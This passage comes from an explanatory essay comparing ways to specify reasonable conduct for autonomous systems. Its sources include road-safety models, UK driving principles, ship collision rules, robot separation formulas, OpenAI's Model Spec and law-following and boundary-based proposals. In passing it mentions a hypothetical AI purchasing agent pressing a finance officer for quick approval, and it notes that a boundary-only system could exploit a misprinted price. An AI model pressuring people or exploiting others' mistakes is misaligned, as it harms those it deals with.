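
Relying on the profile is harder still. One proposed assumption is that other agents will often, but not always, obey traffic law, and very little provably follows from that. Even agents that know each other's rankings may not know what to do. In one example, a car must cross into the oncoming lane to pass some debris. It can wait while the oncoming car speeds up, or pass while the oncoming car keeps its speed. Both outcomes are stable because neither car would gain by changing its own action alone, but if one car passes and the other speeds up, they crash.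 In another example, two cars approach a yellow light and disagree about how long it will last. One slows down, the other drives on, and they collide even though each acted on its own ranking.

### A careful and competent driver

British law instead states the standard in words. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must publish safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. According to the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, the law already uses this benchmark to judge human drivers.

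*Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, reports that the department's earlier request for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. Respondents instead listed behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and driving smoothly, which the department turned into ten principles. For example, a vehicle should respond to hazards proactively, keep "safe margins" in bad weather, behave predictably, and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Unlike RSS, the draft does not put a number on the safe margin.

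The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Small trials won't produce enough data to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and collision statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to allow the vehicle on the road.

Officials can still test for careful driving without defining it, as driving examiners do every day. Britain's driving-test agency has adapted its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, in its approach to automated lane keeping, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as an examiner. Driving instructors also teach without formulas. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that an instructor tells a learner to follow the car in front, rather than to drive 13.7 metres and then accelerate at 0.8 m/s².

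So people can check whether a vehicle meets the British standard, but a machine can't yet do so on its own. Other manufacturers can't plan around the standard very precisely either, because a vehicle that "behaves predictably" may brake at 6 m/s² or at 9, and the designer of the vehicle behind needs to know which. The principles are not yet final. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that the consultation was to run until 9 September and that the final version should go before Parliament in 2027.

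### Ships and factory robots

Some of the rules in the international collision regulations for ships, agreed in 1972, are exact. A ship is overtaking another if it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind a line pointing straight out from the other ship's side. When two powered ships are on crossing courses, the ship that has the other on its right must give way. The other ship, called the *stand-on* vessel, must at first keep its course and speed.

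This last duty matters because the ship giving way plans its turn on the assumption that the other will carry on. If the other ship turns early, even as a precaution, both could end up in the same place. Under the regulations, the stand-on vessel *may* act once it is clear that the other ship is not giving way properly, and it *must* act once the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. This is very close to a layered contract, which adds duties as assumptions fail.

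The regulations are much less exact about timing and speed. Ships must give way in "ample time" and travel at a "safe speed", and the regulations list what affects a safe speed without giving a figure. A single figure would suit few ships, because a loaded tanker can need several kilometres to stop and a launch hardly any distance. Crews who follow the regulations must still take the precautions that ordinary good seamanship requires, which is the reasonable person standard applied to sailors. When Hanna Krasowski and Matthias Althoff translated some of the regulations into temporal logic in 2021, they had to choose numbers that the regulations leave out.

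Safety rules for industrial robots get further because factories control more of the surroundings. One permitted method, *speed and separation monitoring*, keeps a robot far enough from people to stop before it touches anyone. Apart from allowances for measurement errors and for how far someone can reach before the sensors notice, the minimum distance is

d = v(r + s) + ur + b

where *v* is the person's speed, *u* is the robot's speed, *r* is its reaction time, *s* is its stopping time and *b* is its stopping distance. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the standard figure is 1.6 m/s. A robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres to stop must therefore stay about 89 centimetres away. If the person runs at 4 m/s, the necessary distance is 1.85 metres.

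As with RSS, the guarantee depends on assuming a limit to what a person will do. But an employer has much better grounds for that assumption than a road authority, because it can put up a fence, train the staff and forbid running. The formula covers only contact with the moving robot. Whoever installs the robot must judge other workplace dangers, such as a part flying out of its grip, case by case.

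### General conduct in prose

Developers of general AI systems describe good conduct in terms closer to the British principles than to the robot formula. The best-known example is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework", but "formal" here means official, not mathematical.

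OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganizes the document around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and care. OpenAI wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes considering foreseeable consequences, and care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Both ideas are familiar from negligence law. The update also retires much of the detailed guidance on style, moving from rules towards standards in that area.

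Courts can work with vague standards partly because they publish reasoned decisions in difficult cases, which later courts follow. The examples in the Model Spec could serve a similar purpose. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do in hard cases. Anyone dealing with the model needs guidance on those cases more, because they can already mostly predict its behaviour in easy ones.

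Researchers have suggested several other sources for a standard of general conduct. The following case shows how they differ. A supplier quotes an AI purchasing agent £1,200 for a machine that normally costs £12,000. May the agent accept at once, or must it first ask whether the supplier left out a zero?

### Following the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. They are most concerned with high-stakes uses, such as government work, and with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They also argue that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights.

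A great advantage of this proposal is that its standard already exists. Legislatures and courts have spent centuries developing it, it applies to nearly every activity, and people already make plans assuming that others will mostly obey it.

Its weakness is that on many of the questions that matter here, the law only requires people to be reasonable. An agent told to obey the law of negligence has to work out what a court would later find careful, which is the problem the designer wanted to solve. The misprinted quotation raises the same difficulty. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller of hare skins mistakenly quoted a price per pound instead of per skin, which made the price about a third of what was intended. The court would not let the buyer enforce the deal, because the buyer must have realised it was a mistake. A tenfold error is probably clear enough, but if the agent were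 quoted £9,000, it would have to guess whether a court would call that a mistake or a bargain.

The proposal is therefore most useful where the law consists of definite rules, because a program can check whether a payment goes to a company under sanctions but can't prove that an agent was never negligent.

### Learning what people find reasonable

If reasonableness is a matter of judgement, perhaps a machine can learn it. Arbel tested whether language models judge negligence as ordinary people do, by repeating an experiment that Christopher Jaeger had run on people. Jaeger's participants read about four accidents in which somebody had left out a precaution, and rated how negligent that person had been on a 21-point scale. The descriptions varied in whether 90 or 10 per cent of people took the precaution, and in whether it was cheap enough to be worthwhile.

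Arbel gave the same descriptions to seven models and had them play 99 invented people with different ages, incomes and politics. Each answer came from a separate session, so a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. The table shows how many points each change added to the negligence rating.

| Change in the description | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Most people take the precaution | 4.98 | 9.71 |
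| The precaution is worth its cost | 1.11 | 4.41 |

Custom affected both groups' judgements more than cost did, although legal textbooks emphasise cost. Since the models did not simply repeat the textbooks, they seem to have learned something about how ordinary people judge. All but one of the models ranked the two factors as the human participants did. But the effect of custom was roughly twice as large in the models as in the humans, and the effect of cost roughly four times as large (though the effect of cost was not statistically significant among the humans). Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters than at measuring how much it matters, and recommends that judges use them as a reference, much like a dictionary. That is a sensible use, but a rule like the safe distance needs the size of each quantity, which is what the models were worst at estimating.

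Patel and colleagues give further reasons for caution. They asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 for reasonable quantities in 25 legal situations and compared the answers with those of 500 people, about half of whom gave the reasonable quantity and the rest the *ideal* one. The models' answers generally stayed within the human range but varied much less. Nearly all the models said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat, which turns a flexible standard into a fixed rule. Their answers also tended to favour governments and companies. The typical person thought it reasonable to detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the typical model answer was 90 days. The typical person thought a carmaker should spend 15 per cent of its profits on extra safety features, while the typical model answer was 5 per cent. The models answered without context or reasoning,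 so the study shows their first reactions more than their considered judgement.

Uniform answers also help people plan. If every AI landlord gives 24 hours' notice, for example, tenants know how much warning to expect. But nobody chose the 24-hour figure, and the people affected should have a say in choosing a figure that everyone will depend on.

A standard learned from custom can also fail in cases like that of the tugs without radios, because people who judge mainly by what others do might well have excused the owners. The problem gets worse as AI agents do more of the work in a trade, because their own behaviour increasingly becomes the custom. For example, if they all accept misprinted quotations, accepting them becomes normal.

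### Norms that come with a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that developers should align an AI system with norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, rather than with anyone's preferences, whether one user's or humanity's as a whole. It also argues that everyone with a stake in that role should be able to agree to these norms.

People already judge one another this way. A dealer who spots an undervalued painting at a flea market can usually buy it without telling the seller, but a solicitor who noticed that a client was selling a painting too cheaply would have to speak up. So whether the purchasing agent should query the quotation depends on what kind of buyer it is meant to be, and a supplier who knows the agent's role can form some idea of what to expect.

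English law has long used roles to make the duty of care more definite. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy because the doctor had not used a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, and the jury found for the hospital.

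The later history of this test shows what can go wrong. For decades, courts also applied it to how much doctors had to tell patients about the risks of treatment, which let the profession set a duty to inform that suited its own members. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors had not warned a diabetic woman that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during birth. The shoulders did get stuck, and the child was left severely disabled. The Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider important.

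Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that the old norm never qualified, because patients are among those who must agree. That is fair, but they then need a procedure for reaching agreement, and a general assistant has far more stakeholders than a hospital. The assistant also has no settled role. It may act as a tutor, a buyer and something like a doctor in one afternoon, and somebody has to decide which norms apply when a user asks for medical advice while shopping.

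### Respecting boundaries

The last proposal is meant to rely on human judgement as little as possible. In a series of essays begun in 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed treating the *boundaries* of people and groups as a basic concept for AI safety. A cell's membrane, a person's skin and a country's border each control what passes between inside and outside. Dalrymple has suggested using such boundaries in safety specifications, hoping that a limited set of prohibitions could prevent a catastrophe without anyone having to formalize all human values.

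Critch gives a mathematical measure of how far the outside world gets past a boundary. In slightly simplified form, it is

I(inside at t + 1 ; outside at t | inside and boundary at t)

where *I* is *mutual information*, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The measure is zero if, for someone who already knows the present state of the inside and the boundary, the state of the outside adds nothing to a prediction of what happens inside next. In that case, every influence has come through the boundary. A burglar who breaks through a wall makes the measure positive, but a guest who comes in by the door need not.

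This is the most formal of the proposals, and it suits agents that know little about each other, just as a stranger can stay out of your house without knowing what you want. It works especially well for computers, where an account or a file has an exact boundary that a program can enforce.

It works much less well for minds. A surgeon's knife crosses the skin, but with the patient's consent. A lie enters through the ears, an ordinary part of the boundary, so the measure can be zero even if the lie ruins the listener. To permit the surgery and forbid the lie, a specification would have to define valid consent and legitimate influence, the same definitions that were missing when the purchasing agent pressed the finance officer for a quick approval. Groups are harder still. If an employee gives an outsider the company's password, somebody has to decide whether the company granted access or the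 outsider broke in.

The misprinted quotation crosses no boundary, because the supplier sent it freely. A system that only respected boundaries could accept it and keep the profit.

### Standards that others can plan around

| Standard | Can people write it precisely? | Can a machine check it? | Can others rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship regulations | Positions yes, timing no | In part | Mostly, among trained crews |
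| Model Spec | No, it is prose | Only by using judgement | In easy cases |
| Existing law | Definite rules yes, negligence no | Definite rules only | Yes, where the law is settled |
| Learned judgement | No, it stays inside a model | A model can rate conduct but prove nothing | Only if they can consult the same model |
| Role norms | Where a profession has written them | Rarely | Yes, if they know the role |
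| Boundaries | For files and property, not for minds | Often, for computers | Yes, where the boundary is visible |

A standard can do well in one column and badly in another. The ship regulations are imprecise about timing, but crews rely on them because crews have similar training and know what others will probably consider ample time. Learned judgement has nearly the opposite problem. Anyone with access to the model can get a numerical rating in seconds, but the next version may give a different one, and an agent that planned around the old rating will then be wrong.

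Companies that trade through AI agents could deal with the misprinted quotation without settling what is reasonable, by agreeing that any price less than half the previous one needs confirmation before it binds anybody. A program can check this, and a supplier who knows that buyers follow the rule can stop worrying about missing zeros. The rule will sometimes delay a genuine bargain, and it will miss a mistaken price drop of 40 per cent that a decent person would have queried. The fixed braking limit in RSS also gives up some accuracy about what is reasonable so that others know what to expect.
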